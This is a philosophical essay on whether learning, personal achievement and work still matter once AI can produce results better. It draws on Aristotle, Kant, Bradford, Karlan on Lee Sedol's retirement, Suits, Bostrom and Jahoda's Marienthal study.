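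They also suggest that mastering difficult material is so often useful that people may mistake it for something valuable in itself, as a miser does with money.

Newman claimed that any real knowledge is its own reward. A defender could reply that knowing the number of grains in a handful has some value for its own sake, but less than a minute's rest. It seems more plausible that the value lies in understanding rather than in facts. Newman himself says that knowledge is most clearly an end in itself when a person has used reason to see how truths bear on one another. In *Discourse 6. Knowledge Viewed in Relation to Learning*, he says that education teaches the intellect "to reach out towards truth, and to grasp it". Hurka likewise ranks knowledge higher the more it explains, so the theory of evolution, which explains a great deal, would rank well above the number of grains in a handful.

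### Why nobody can understand something for you

AI can give someone a fact almost instantly, but it can't give them understanding in the same way. Aristotle describes a healer who knows from experience that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and others with the same illness, but doesn't know why. Someone who knows the cause can teach it, which Aristotle considers a sign of real knowledge.

One of his own examples shows the difference. If the sides of a square are one metre long, its diagonal is √2 metres. No fraction exactly equals √2, so no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal.

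Suppose that Maya asks a chatbot whether √2 is a fraction, and it correctly answers that it isn't. She believes it, and since chatbots are reliable about such things, she arguably knows it. Ines works through a proof:

1. Suppose that √2 = p ÷ q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even. The square of an odd number is odd, so p must be even too. Call it 2r.
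3. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², which means that q is also even.
4. But then p and q have 2 as a common factor, which contradicts the first step. So √2 is not a fraction.

What Maya has learned about √2 doesn't help her work out whether √3 is also irrational, but Ines can adapt the proof. She replaces "even" with "a multiple of 3", and every step still works. If she tries the same thing with √4, the proof has to fail, because √4 is 2. She can find the fault in the second step, since a square can be a multiple of 4 even if the number itself isn't, as with 6² = 36. Comparing these cases shows her why the proof works when it does, which the original proof didn't explain.

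Aristotle noticed that understanding changes what surprises people. Beginners are amazed that no unit of length can exactly measure both the side and the diagonal of a square, but nothing would amaze a geometer more than finding one that could.

Maya can also ask the chatbot about √3 and √4, and it will answer correctly. She can ask for the proof too, but then she has to see for herself why an odd number has an odd square. The chatbot can rephrase the point, draw a diagram or give her an easier example first. If she still doesn't see it, she doesn't understand the proof, however good the explanation is. A chatbot can do nearly all the explaining, but she has to do the last part herself. That is a reason for people to think for themselves, even if they use a chatbot to help.

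Alison Hills made a similar point about ethics in 2009. She describes Eleanor, who has doubts about eating meat. Instead of thinking about it further, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her it is wrong. Even if Eleanor now knows it is wrong, she doesn't understand why. According to Hills, someone who understands why can follow an explanation, give it in her own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Eleanor can't say whether the same reasons apply to eggs or leather.

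Hills thinks moral understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons, and she can't do that if she doesn't grasp them. Paulina Sliwa has replied that relying on moral advice is often responsible. Someone who knows she is too angry to judge a quarrel fairly may do best to trust a friend. It can therefore be right to act on advice in a particular case, even though a person who only ever followed advice would not understand why her actions were right.

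Other philosophers have argued that understanding is worth more than knowledge. Plato pointed out that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets there just as surely as one who knows the way. In 2003, Jonathan Kvanvig concluded from puzzles like this that knowledge may have no value beyond that of true belief. He argued that understanding does have further value, because a person who understands grasps how the pieces of information fit together.

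Duncan Pritchard imagines a child who learns from an adult that faulty wiring burned down the house. The child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could cause a fire. Pritchard argues that understanding is worth having for its own sake because it is an achievement of a person's own abilities, and achievements are worth having for their own sake. His argument can be no stronger than this claim about achievements.

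The extended mind argument could be used to object that if Otto's notebook can hold his beliefs, a chatbot might hold Maya's understanding, since with her phone she could explain the proof and extend it to √3. To explain what counts as writing, Aylsworth and Castro describe Ray, who hasn't read the book for his philosophy course. His classmate Rosa dictates an essay and he takes down every word, but when the professor asks him about it, he can't explain the thoughts in it. Saying that Rosa and Ray together understand the book wouldn't help Ray much. Maya would be in the same position if she read out an explanation she couldn't follow.

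This also affects what AI's mathematical discoveries are worth to people. Vallier mentions the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could have checked by hand. The proof was enough for those who wanted only the result, but it disappointed many mathematicians because it gave them little sense of why the theorem was true.

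### A book that understands for me

Maya may not mind what she is missing. In *An Answer to the Question: What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant criticised people who could think for themselves but found it easier not to. He called their condition "minority", as if they were children under a guardian, and defined it as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's direction. In his view, people are at fault for it if they lack courage rather than intelligence.

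Kant thought people like remaining minors, letting others think for them, because it is easy. He imagines having "a book that understands for me", a spiritual adviser to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet. "I need not think, if only I can pay", he writes. He is being ironic. The book gives its owner an excuse not to try, but it can't understand anything for him, just as a chatbot can't for its user.

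He also thought that dependence sustains itself. Guardians keep people in something like a toddler's walking frame, then warn them that walking alone is dangerous. A few falls would teach them to walk, but the first one usually frightens them out of trying again. Similarly, Liu and colleagues suggested that people who ask AI for the answer at the first obstacle never learn that being stuck is often temporary.

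Kant concludes that people may postpone enlightenment for a while but must not renounce it. His main premise is that human nature is meant for progress in understanding, so anyone who gives up thinking for good, or prevents later generations from thinking, violates a right of humanity. Readers who don't believe human nature has a purpose will resist this premise. His example of the doctor is also odd, because following competent medical advice usually shows good judgement.

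Kant probably didn't want everyone to be their own doctor. He was mainly concerned with religion, where he thought letting others think for you did the most harm, and he accepted that officers and officials must often follow orders, provided they are free to criticise those orders in public. His distinction between postponing enlightenment and renouncing it is more useful than the doctor example. Someone who lets AI handle her taxes this year has postponed learning about tax, perhaps for ever, without giving up thinking. Someone who takes her beliefs about God, politics and how to live from it comes much closer to giving up thinking. Unlike Kant's guardians, a chatbot will explain its answer to anyone who asks.

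### Is there a duty to write your own essays?

Aylsworth and Castro use Kant's ethics to argue that students should not have ChatGPT write their humanities papers, meaning papers that argue for or against a conclusion, such as that we have free will. They find the usual objections inadequate. Using ChatGPT isn't cheating if the teacher allows it. Students might lose an ability, but people often lose abilities without harm. And even if writing is a form of thinking, a student can still ask why she should think about the paper's topic.

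They want an answer that names something valuable for its own sake, gives a reason to believe it has that value, and explains why writing is a good way to pursue it. They illustrate the last requirement with an example from Mark Schroeder. Eating his car would supply him with certain nutrients, but that doesn't mean he should eat it.

What has final value, on their view, is "humanity" in Kant's sense, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. They also call it autonomy. Their argument runs as follows:

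1. Humanity has final value, so you have a duty to cultivate your own.
2. If you have a duty to cultivate something and come across a good and unique chance to do so, you ought to take it unless you have a good reason not to.
3. Writing your own humanities papers is a chance of this kind.
4. So you ought to write them yourself.

One argument that humanity has final value starts with someone who denies it. When she gives her reasons, she uses the capacity whose value she denies, and so endorses it. Another argument draws on James Griffin, who imagined a kindly despot offering to make all your decisions and make you much happier. Griffin would refuse because he wants to remain his own master.

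Under the second premise, the duty to cultivate humanity lets people pass up some opportunities, but it rules out some excuses for doing so. Aylsworth and Castro use David Velleman's example of someone who has decided to swim two mornings a week. If she skips a session just because she doesn't feel like going, she was never really committed to swimming.

Students write papers just as they are starting to make their own decisions about work, money and family. A student who writes about Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* may change how she lives, and she gets an expert's comments on her reasoning. If ChatGPT writes the paper, she misses out on both. Aylsworth and Castro do not object to using a chatbot for an expenses report. They also say that a student's duty to write her own papers depends on teachers setting worthwhile assignments and reading them with care.

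Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, objects that they use "humanity" in two senses. They define it as self-governance, or deciding which ends to pursue, but their argument for its final value is about reasoning in general. Someone who argues about the value of humanity is considering a theoretical question, not deciding how to live. So even if nobody can avoid relying on reasoning, it doesn't follow that self-governance has final value.

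The argument has a further weakness, since relying on something doesn't commit anyone to valuing it for its own sake. Someone can use a ladder while believing that ladders have only instrumental value. Sticker advises Aylsworth and Castro to stop looking for an irrefutable proof and simply claim that self-governance is valuable. This seems right, and Griffin's example of the despot supports the simpler claim well enough.

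Sticker's other main objection is that the argument would require too much. If it is wrong to pass up one humanities essay, it must be worse to pass up a whole humanities degree, which offers dozens of such opportunities. Yet nobody wrongs herself by studying medicine. Aylsworth and Castro could reply that medicine develops a student's humanity just as well. But then a student could also let AI write her essay and develop her humanity in some other way, such as spending the evening with friends or doing mathematics for fun.

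Sticker would rather apply Kant's principle to how AI use affects other people. He mentions workers in Kenya and Nigeria who earned as little as $1.50 an hour sorting through disturbing material to refine AI models, and authors whose books AI companies allegedly copied without permission. These serious concerns bear on whether to use AI at all, rather than on whether learning is valuable.

In *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026), Aylsworth and Castro defend their argument against all of Sticker's objections. Their original paper partly answers the worry about degrees, because it allows people to pass up an opportunity for a good reason. Wanting to treat the sick is a good reason not to study philosophy, but a student who wants to finish an essay by ten o'clock usually doesn't have a good reason to skip the thinking. This answer works well for the medical student, but less well for someone who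 delegates one essay to do something equally worthwhile. If there are many good ways to become more autonomous, no single essay is likely to be indispensable.

How much essays contribute to autonomy is also uncertain. Aylsworth and Castro cite research suggesting that writing helps students think critically, but nobody has shown that students who write philosophy papers choose better careers or hold more considered values. They also value writing a paper ultimately for the sake of autonomy, because it develops autonomy or perhaps because the reasoning it involves is part of being autonomous. Their argument therefore gives students a good reason to learn to weigh reasons, but not a reason to learn Latin or astronomy for its own sake.

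### Language and thought

The philosopher Anastasia Berg thinks more than autonomy is at stake. In an essay that the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *A.I. threatens our ability to understand the world*, she reports that over half the students in a large course of hers used AI for their final take-home exams, although she had forbidden it. She had asked about recent work in philosophy, but some of the exams discussed ideas from medieval theology that happened to share their names with the titles of that work.

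She argues that people think in and through language, and that they master language only through long practice, which in modern societies includes close familiarity with human writing. Students who leave their reading and writing to AI miss this practice. They therefore risk losing the ability to think at all, as well as the ability to follow a news report, read a medical consent form or take part in a democracy.

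Berg therefore worries most about uses of AI that seem harmless, such as summarising a reading, which many people accept even though they object to AI writing whole essays. She thinks working out what a text argues, and how, is a central part of understanding it. On her view, Lily Brown, who used ChatGPT's summaries to get through her philosophy readings, may have skipped the most valuable part of the work. But if a summary helped Brown return to a text she would otherwise have abandoned, she got more practice with difficult language.

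People can probably do some kinds of thinking without language. Some adults who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and play chess. But they had language for decades before the stroke, so they don't show that a child could learn to think without it. People in societies without writing also think well, which suggests that only some kinds of thought require reading and writing. It is difficult to follow a long argument or compare two versions of one without having learned to read closely.

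Berg's students had also been speaking for nearly twenty years before they met her, so even those who cheated were unlikely to lose their "most elementary powers of thought". Her argument is more persuasive about children, who are still acquiring the language they will think in, and about complex arguments, which most people learn to follow only with practice. In both cases the reason to learn is instrumental, but better AI does little to weaken it because people use language for so many things, including understanding for its own sake.

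### A reason to learn, but not a duty to learn everything

If understanding is valuable for its own sake, everyone has some reason to learn, even when AI can produce every result that learning used to produce. But that reason may be weak, since something valuable for its own sake can matter less than something useful. For example, a parent who is enjoying a history of Rome should put it down when her child has a fever, even though she reads the book for its own sake and takes the child's temperature only to help the child get well.

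Time spent learning could be put to other good uses, some of which are also worthwhile for their own sake. Newman declined to say how knowledge compares with wealth, power, honour or comfort. He also quoted Cicero, who thought it wrong to let the search for truth draw people away from their public duties. Neither thought that the value of knowledge for its own sake settled how much time anyone should give it.

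Learning can be good in itself without being necessary for a good life. If friendship, pleasure and kindness are also good in themselves, a person can live well with plenty of these and little learning, though her life may lack something. Having a reason to do something also doesn't make it a duty. People have a reason to see the Alps, but they do nothing wrong by staying at home. Kant, Aylsworth and Castro defend a duty to think for oneself, particularly about how to live, but this duty doesn't extend to every subject.

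Nobody can learn everything for herself. Someone who wants to understand how vaccines work has to take the chemistry of the glass vial on trust, as she would have before AI. She can also accept help with the part she does want to understand. Aristotle thought a wise person could contemplate alone but might do it better with fellow workers, and a chatbot that answers questions could play some of that role.

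The parent who asked why children should have to know how to interpret Shakespeare was asking what use the skill has. One possible answer is that being able to understand what Macbeth is saying is worth having whether or not it is useful. That is a reason to let the child try the difficult passages before a chatbot explains them, though this particular child might get more from astronomy.

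## Does an achievement keep its worth when a machine could do better?

Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later. He said he was "not at the top even if I become the number one", because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this remark and asks whether other people who work hard at something AI does better have the same reason to despair. Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean professional Go, but his complaint is worth examining whatever his motives were. It amounts to this:

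1. Years of hard work at Go were worthwhile because they gave him a chance of being the best player there is.
2. Programs now play better than any person, so nobody has that chance.
3. So the hard work is no longer worthwhile.

Programs generally play Go better than people do. *Ten Years after Lee Sedol* (Lee Bok-jin, 2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games against KataGo in July 2026. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a series that a person won. But when Go players are of unequal strength, the weaker one often gets extra stones at the start, so winning a series doesn't by itself show that a person plays better than the program. The argument depends mainly on whether being the best was what made the work worthwhile.

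### Losing first place

Karlan accepts that being the greatest of all time is worth something, but not much. If only five people in the universe ever played Go, all of them badly, the best of them would be the greatest player of all time, but this would hardly matter. If two brilliant players met many times and one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would lie in the games they played rather than in who won. On this view, AlphaGo lowered Lee's rank but left most of the value of his play intact.

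Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo belongs in the ranking. A fighter jet is faster than Usain Bolt, but nobody thinks less of Bolt for it. One could object that thinking is different from running, because people were not used to being outthought. Karlan replies that if we discovered aliens who could reason as well as we do, developing our own reason would be no less good for us.

The comparison with the jet leaves out that top Go players showed others how to play, whereas sprinters don't show anyone the fastest way to get somewhere. Karlan counts the games themselves, which people study for their beauty and strategy, as one source of value in top-level Go, alongside the achievement of playing them. Today someone who wants to know the best move can ask a program. Yeon (2026), in *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*, reports that AI changed what it meant to be a Go professional, and that this weighed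 heavily in Lee's decision to retire. Besides his rank, Lee may have lost his role in showing others how to play.

Few people ever had that role. A club player who already ranked below ten thousand people now ranks below a few programs too, which changes very little. A stronger opponent can even make a success more impressive. Lee won one of his five games against AlphaGo, and people still celebrate that win because AlphaGo was so hard to beat.

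### Difficulty and competence

Whether an achievement keeps its worth depends on where its worth comes from. The best-known account is by the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product (Bradford 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*). Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the summit is not. The product need not be valuable; for example, there is nothing valuable about being on the far side of a finishing line. Bradford thinks achievements are good in themselves because difficulty exercises the will and competence exercises reason, and both are central human capacities.

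Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, sets out the two conditions, difficulty and competence, more exactly. A task's difficulty depends on how much effort the person has to make, and only effort above a certain intensity counts, so an easy task doesn't become difficult just by lasting a long time. A person brings about a product competently if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions cause it, and beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more.

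A well-known puzzle shows how this applies to AI. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left after two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. They can't, because every domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

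Suppose Ana finds this proof alone. She spends an afternoon arranging dominoes, begins to suspect that the task is impossible, and then thinks of the colours. She worked hard and knows how each step leads to the conclusion, so this is clearly an achievement. It would still be one if the idea had come from a lucky glance at the board, because Bradford allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

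Ben gets stuck after an hour and asks a chatbot for a hint. The hint is to think about the colours, and he finishes the proof in two minutes. He made an effort and he understands the result, but the colours are nearly the whole idea, so he mostly completed the proof rather than found it. If the hint had only been to count something other than the total number of squares, he would have had more left to discover, and finishing the proof would have been a greater achievement.

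Chloe asks for the proof and gets it in seconds, with no real effort. As with the helicopter ride, she knows that her request will produce the result, but almost nothing about the steps in between, which make up most of the causal chain. If she then works hard to understand the proof, that understanding can still be an achievement.

All three proofs are equally good, and Chloe's method was the best for someone who only needed to know about the dominoes. Ana's achievement is no smaller because a chatbot could have solved the puzzle instantly, since the effort and competence were her own. Not everyone who gets a proof from AI is in Chloe's position. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents to a result in number theory, which presumably took both effort and expertise.

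Bradford's emphasis on effort has odd consequences. Von Kriegstein points out that an Olympic gold medal might be no more of an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile in an hour is for a third-grader. Karlan describes an example from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, in which a brother and sister in Elizabethan England are equally gifted poets. He has every opportunity and writes great poems, while she fits her writing around housework and writes worse ones. It seems wrong to say that the extra difficulty she faced makes up for the worse poems, since it was what held her back.

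Hirji argues that achievements also get their value from other capacities, such as creativity. On this view, Ana's idea about the colours would be valuable even if it had come to her easily. Ben got that idea from his chatbot. So the two accounts rank the three proofs in the same order, though for different reasons.

Bradford's account also helps explain why it might be worth writing an essay yourself but not washing clothes by hand. She accepts that washing clothes on a washboard would be difficult and therefore an achievement, but thinks you have more valuable achievements to spend the time on. People also bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, which Bradford takes as a sign that they find difficult things worth doing for their own sake. Some of them may have other reasons, such as enjoying the smell of baking.

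### If AI makes everything easier

If everyone gets hints as good as Ben's, perhaps nothing will be difficult enough to count as an achievement. Karlan answers that people who get better help will attempt harder things. Gymnasts today perform vaults that would have astonished spectators in the 1940s, and they still find gymnastics difficult.

Go fits this pattern. Jang (2026), in *AI Advances after AlphaGo*, reports that Lee compares the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo to that between heaven and earth. Lee also said Go had shown that the better people understand and learn from AI, the faster they improve. Lee, now retired, may be flattering his successor, but game records also show that professionals have played better and more novel moves since 2016. Winning is no easier for them, because their opponents have improved too.

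Karlan's answer works less well when the task stays the same. A student who gets hints on every homework problem could move on to harder problems, but only if the hints teach her something, and her school may never assign any.

Karlan worries more about inequality. If AI helps people achieve more, it may help most those who can already afford good training, and achievement may become more like motor racing, where success takes a great deal of money. In Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026), Lee says that AI has widened the skill gap between Go players because the top ones use it better. This is one man's impression, and money is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, since KataGo is free. Strong players probably understand more of what it shows them.

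### Achievement gaps at work

Lee chose to stop playing, but a worker whose job AI takes over may have no choice. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation can deprive people of achievements at work even if they keep their jobs. They judge an achievement by weighing four conditions together.

| Condition | What makes the achievement greater | How automation may affect it |
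|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | The work produces something more valuable | People are left with less important tasks |
| Causal contribution | The person plays a significant part, and not by luck | Machines do the part that matters |
| Cost | The person commits more effort, time or attention | Machines save people the effort |
| Voluntariness | The person acts freely | Little direct effect |

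How much people can claim as their own achievement depends largely on how they divide the work with machines. Engineers who design a car and have robots build it still do the creative part. Workers who repair the robots are more like a touring musician's road crew, who are essential to the concert but don't perform. Workers who build a car that an algorithm has designed, or who follow a scanner's route through a warehouse, contribute even less of their own judgement. Danaher and Nyholm think people who supervise the machines have the best chance of achievement, but most workers will never get such jobs. Even AlphaGo's designers couldn't take credit for its particular moves, which surprised them.

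Automation sometimes adds effort instead of saving it. An Uber driver no longer has to look for passengers, but may have to drive longer hours to earn a decent wage. Danaher and Nyholm argue that extra effort makes an achievement greater only if it isn't arbitrary. Nobody earns more praise by making a task harder for no reason, and driving longer because fares are low is not a greater achievement.

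They call these lost opportunities "achievement gaps" and present them as the reverse of "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and it seems right to blame someone, but nobody is to blame. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, notes that Tigard disputed this comparison in 2021, arguing that there is no matching gap in praise. If you learn that your friend's birthday greeting came from an automated calendar, you realise that nobody did anything thoughtful, and you don't go on looking for someone to thank.

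Tigard is probably right that "gap" is a misleading word here, but he agrees that workers may miss out on achievements. When that happens, the worker who could have done something worthwhile loses out, not the people who would have praised her.

### When achievements spread, and when the loss is freedom

Scripter's own objection is more damaging. Even if Danaher and Nyholm show that automation removes some achievements, it doesn't follow that workers will have fewer overall, because automation can also create achievements. Scripter describes two ways this might happen.

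When AI takes over one part of a job, it can help less skilled people achieve the job's main aim. If AI diagnoses cancer as well as the best specialists, those specialists lose a hard-won distinction. But the purpose of diagnosis is to save patients, and doctors in remote places would be able to save patients they would otherwise have lost.

People swap one achievement for another when AI frees them to do something else that is difficult and worthwhile. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over calculations that used to be hard and tedious, so economists now spend much more time on the conceptual side of their models. Bank tellers made a more modest swap when cash machines arrived, moving from counting out money to advising customers.

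Scripter considers an obvious objection to achievement spread. If a company sold a device that let anyone cure any illness with a touch, using it would save lives but would hardly be an achievement. He replies that medicine is not like this, at least in the near and medium term, because treating and looking after patients stays difficult even when diagnosis becomes easy. That reply is fair as long as AI does only part of the job. As AI takes over more of the rest, the doctor's work comes closer to using the device, which patients should welcome even if doctors have mixed feelings.

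Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe what is wrong with warehouse work. Choosing your own route past the shelves was never much of an achievement, and fetching hundreds of items at speed is still physically hard. The problem is that the scanner takes away workers' control. It directs them where to go and lets managers track how fast they get there. One Amazon worker said that eight hours can feel like 24 "because you are in a limbo".

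Scripter calls this loss an "autonomy gap", and the distinction affects which remedies would help. A manager who thinks workers lack achievement might start a prize for the fastest picker, which would leave the surveillance in place and perhaps make it worse. Giving the workers more say over their pace and route would help more, even if their work became no more impressive.

### Cures and chess

People do some things mainly for the result and others mainly for the sake of doing them. One way to tell which is to imagine being handed the result now. A patient waiting for a cure would be delighted. A chess player whose opponent resigned before the first move would win without getting to play.

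Suppose a medical researcher is two years away from a cure when AI finds one overnight. She loses what might have been the great achievement of her life, and she can reasonably be sad about that. But it would be deeply wrong to make patients wait two years so that she could have it. When other people need a result, the value of someone achieving it herself is a very weak reason not to use AI.

This is why Karlan expects AI to displace some scientific achievements. Predicting a protein's shape took great skill and ingenuity until the AI system AlphaFold could do it. The skill may be as admirable as ever, but universities paid people to use it because biologists needed the predictions. People could still practise it as a game, but they probably wouldn't be paid a salary for it.

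Mathematics is harder to classify. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that a proof by AI, even a sound one, has value only insofar as it contributes to mathematicians' shared work by stimulating their thinking. That seems right about many theorems, which have no other use, but it is too strong as a general claim. A proof that aircraft software can't fail in a certain way is valuable to the passengers even if no mathematician finds it interesting.

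*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) points out that a published paper also used to certify that its author had practised mathematics at a high level and fully understood something. Once AI can write the paper, it no longer certifies this, and the essay predicts that the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to keep showing one another what they are worth. Ana's proof and Chloe's look the same on paper, so Ana would need some way to show that she had worked alone. Chess tournaments have people play in a room without computers, but that is impractical for a proof that takes three years.

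### A life of chosen difficulty

If AI eventually produces everything people need, they will still have the activities worth doing for their own sake. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought these were all games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there by hand, because without the rule there would be no golf.

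Suits imagines a utopia in which machines instantly supply whatever people want. A man named Striver grows bored and decides to build a house with his own hands, though the machines could give him one. Another, Seeker, wants to make scientific discoveries, though every answer is already on file, so he works them out without looking them up. Suits says that both men are playing games. Seeker is like someone doing a crossword whose solution is printed on another page. If AI became capable enough, Ana would be in the same position with her dominoes.

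Nick Bostrom explores a similar world in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which they no longer need to make an effort at anything. Many people imagine that without work they would spend their time exercising, learning and raising children. But if a pill could make you fit, a machine could put knowledge into your head, and a robot could raise your children better than you could, these activities would lose their practical purpose too.

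One of Bostrom's answers is that people can give themselves artificial purposes. Someone who decides to run a marathon can't have a robot run it for her, because running it herself is part of the goal. Once she has adopted the goal, she really does need to train.

Suits himself raises the obvious objection that such a life would feel pointless, because nothing would depend on whether she succeeded. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia who discover that they have only been playing games. They feel that their lives are worthless, and start to persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

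Part of this objection seems right. If two women row the same stretch of rough sea with equal skill, one to take a sick child to hospital and the other for exercise, both achieve something difficult, but the first achieves more. Danaher and Nyholm's condition about the value of the output implies this. If nobody ever needed to be rowed to hospital again, rowers' achievements would lose that extra value. We should be glad of that, since the extra value existed only because children fell ill far from help.

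The second woman's row was still worth something, though, and people seldom find a sport pointless just because lives don't depend on it. Chosen difficulty also doesn't have to be the arbitrary kind that Danaher and Nyholm reject. Golf's rules aren't needed to move a ball, but they create a test of skill, whereas tying one hand behind your back to fill in a form does not.

It is harder to say whether activities like games and crosswords could fill a whole life. Most people who play games today also have children, jobs or friends who depend on them, so we can infer little from their enjoyment about a life in which nothing depended on them. Someone who can get any result by asking a machine also has to keep choosing not to ask. Crossword solvers do this easily, but it might become tiresome if it applied to everything a person did.

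However, Suits goes too far in concluding that only games would be left. A girl who wants her father to come to her school concert doesn't want a robot to come instead, however well it listens. Bostrom allows for purposes like the father's, which come from people's ties to one another and from the traditions they share. These purposes remain even when AI can do everything else, because others want a particular person to fulfill them.

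### What chess and Go can show

Machines have played chess better than people since the 1990s, but people haven't given up the game. Karlan cites registrations on the largest chess website as evidence that chess was more popular in 2020 than ever before. Grandmasters still compete for large prizes and have adopted new openings from chess programs, and very fast forms of the game have become more popular.

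Registrations are imperfect evidence, since many people sign up and soon stop playing. The year 2020 was also unusual, because lockdowns kept people at home and a television series about chess, *The Queen's Gambit*, was a hit. The figures are still strong evidence against the claim that superhuman machines destroy people's interest in playing, though they don't show that computers made chess popular.

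There is less evidence about Go. Lee left, but other professionals kept competing, and his successor is still trying to beat the machines. Jung (2026), in *Ten Years after AlphaGo*, reports that a newspaper and a publisher of maths workbooks staged Shin's games against KataGo, presumably because they expected people to watch. We can't tell from either game how many players became discouraged without saying so. Karlan acknowledges that if enough people feel as Lee did, they may stop playing, whatever philosophers tell them about the value of achievement.

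*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) treats chess as a precedent for how people might go on doing mathematics and science alongside stronger machines. Chess is a good precedent for mathematics that people do for love, but a poor one for research that others pay for because they need the results. Nobody needs the outcome of a chess game enough to have a computer play it instead, whereas a hospital that needs a treatment will take it from whoever finds it first, whether a person or a machine.

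Games also have unusually clear boundaries. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, notes that Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. This helped AlphaGo learn, and it also lets organisers easily hold a contest for people only and say who won. Scientists, by contrast, have no rule against using the best available instrument, and it would be unwise to adopt one.

Art may be closer to chess. Spectators prefer to watch human champions even though programs play better, so readers and listeners may care that a person made the work. This probably matters more to them for a memoir than for the picture on a cereal box. But a reader who wants a human author often has to trust the publisher, whereas chess spectators can see who is playing.

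## What does work give people besides pay?

Achievement is only one thing a job can offer, and many jobs offer little of it. A receptionist may value her colleagues' company, the routine or knowing that people rely on her. If AI did her work, she could lose all of these along with her pay.

AI could take over a person's whole job and leave them unemployed. It could take over only the interesting part, so that they keep the job but enjoy it less. Or it could take over the drudgery and leave them with the part they like. Most research on work and wellbeing compares people who have jobs with people who don't, so it offers little evidence about people whose jobs become duller or more pleasant.

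### Two lists of what work provides

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed during the Great Depression. One woman told them that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money. She explained that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive" (quoted in Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022).

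The villagers suddenly had plenty of free time, which Jahoda's team called a "tragic gift". Many did little with it. The workers' library lent only about half as many books in 1931 as in 1929, although it had stopped charging for loans. The villagers were poor and anxious, unlike the people Aristotle expected to turn to philosophy once they had leisure.

Jahoda later turned her findings into a theory, which Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*. People take jobs to earn money, but jobs also provide five things that nobody designed them to provide:

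- a structure for the day, the week and the year
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a shared purpose, or the sense of being useful to others
- status
- activity, since people tend to be idle when nothing outside them sets a goal

Jahoda believed everyone needs these things to stay mentally healthy. She thought hobbies and volunteering provide some of them but can seldom replace a job completely.

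In *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016), the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog ask instead what a fair labour market would give people. They list four goods: excellence, contributing to society, community and recognition. Excellence covers both developing a skill and what a person accomplishes with it. Community means doing things together on relatively free and equal terms, so it requires more than Jahoda's social contact. Someone whose manager watches and corrects her all day has plenty of contact but may have no community.

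A job can provide one of these goods without the others. Gheaus and Herzog mention a lonely gravedigger, who can see that her work is useful but gets no recognition or company from it. The young Karl Marx, struggling alone with difficult ideas, was achieving some kind of excellence but did not know whether it would ever benefit anyone.

### Which of these need a job, and which need thinking?

The two lists overlap, so they can be combined.

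| What a job can provide | Who lists it | Where else people find it | Does it take much thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Jahoda | School, religion, looking after children | No |
| Activity | Jahoda | Housework, sport, hobbies | No |
| Contact or community | Both | Clubs, neighbours, volunteering | Seldom |
| Purpose or contribution | Both | Caring for relatives, volunteering | Often not |
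| Status or recognition | Both | Family, sport, local politics | Depends on what others admire |
| Excellence | Gheaus and Herzog | Music, crafts, study | Usually |

Activities outside paid work can also provide everything in the table. According to Gheaus and Herzog, jobs matter so much mainly because they take up so much time. Someone who works full time and looks after children has little time left to get good at the violin or run a club, and she can't buy excellence or community with her wages. If people worked far fewer hours, or received a basic income (a regular payment from the state whether or not they work), they could look for these goods elsewhere.

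Of these benefits, only excellence usually requires hard thinking, and it includes excellence in physical skills. A refuse collector, for example, has a routine, colleagues and an obviously useful job. So AI could take over much of the thinking in someone's work and still leave most of the benefits that Jahoda, Gheaus and Herzog describe.

Contribution may not take much thinking, but it is still vulnerable because it requires that somebody needs the work. A government could give people a routine and some company by paying them to dig holes and fill them in again, but they would know the work was pointless. *Good Work*, a philosophical essay, criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating contribution. It argues that in most cases people want work, and the self-realisation they find in it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, a job may lose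 much of its value to the people doing it once AI could do it better, even if they keep the job and still find it pleasant.

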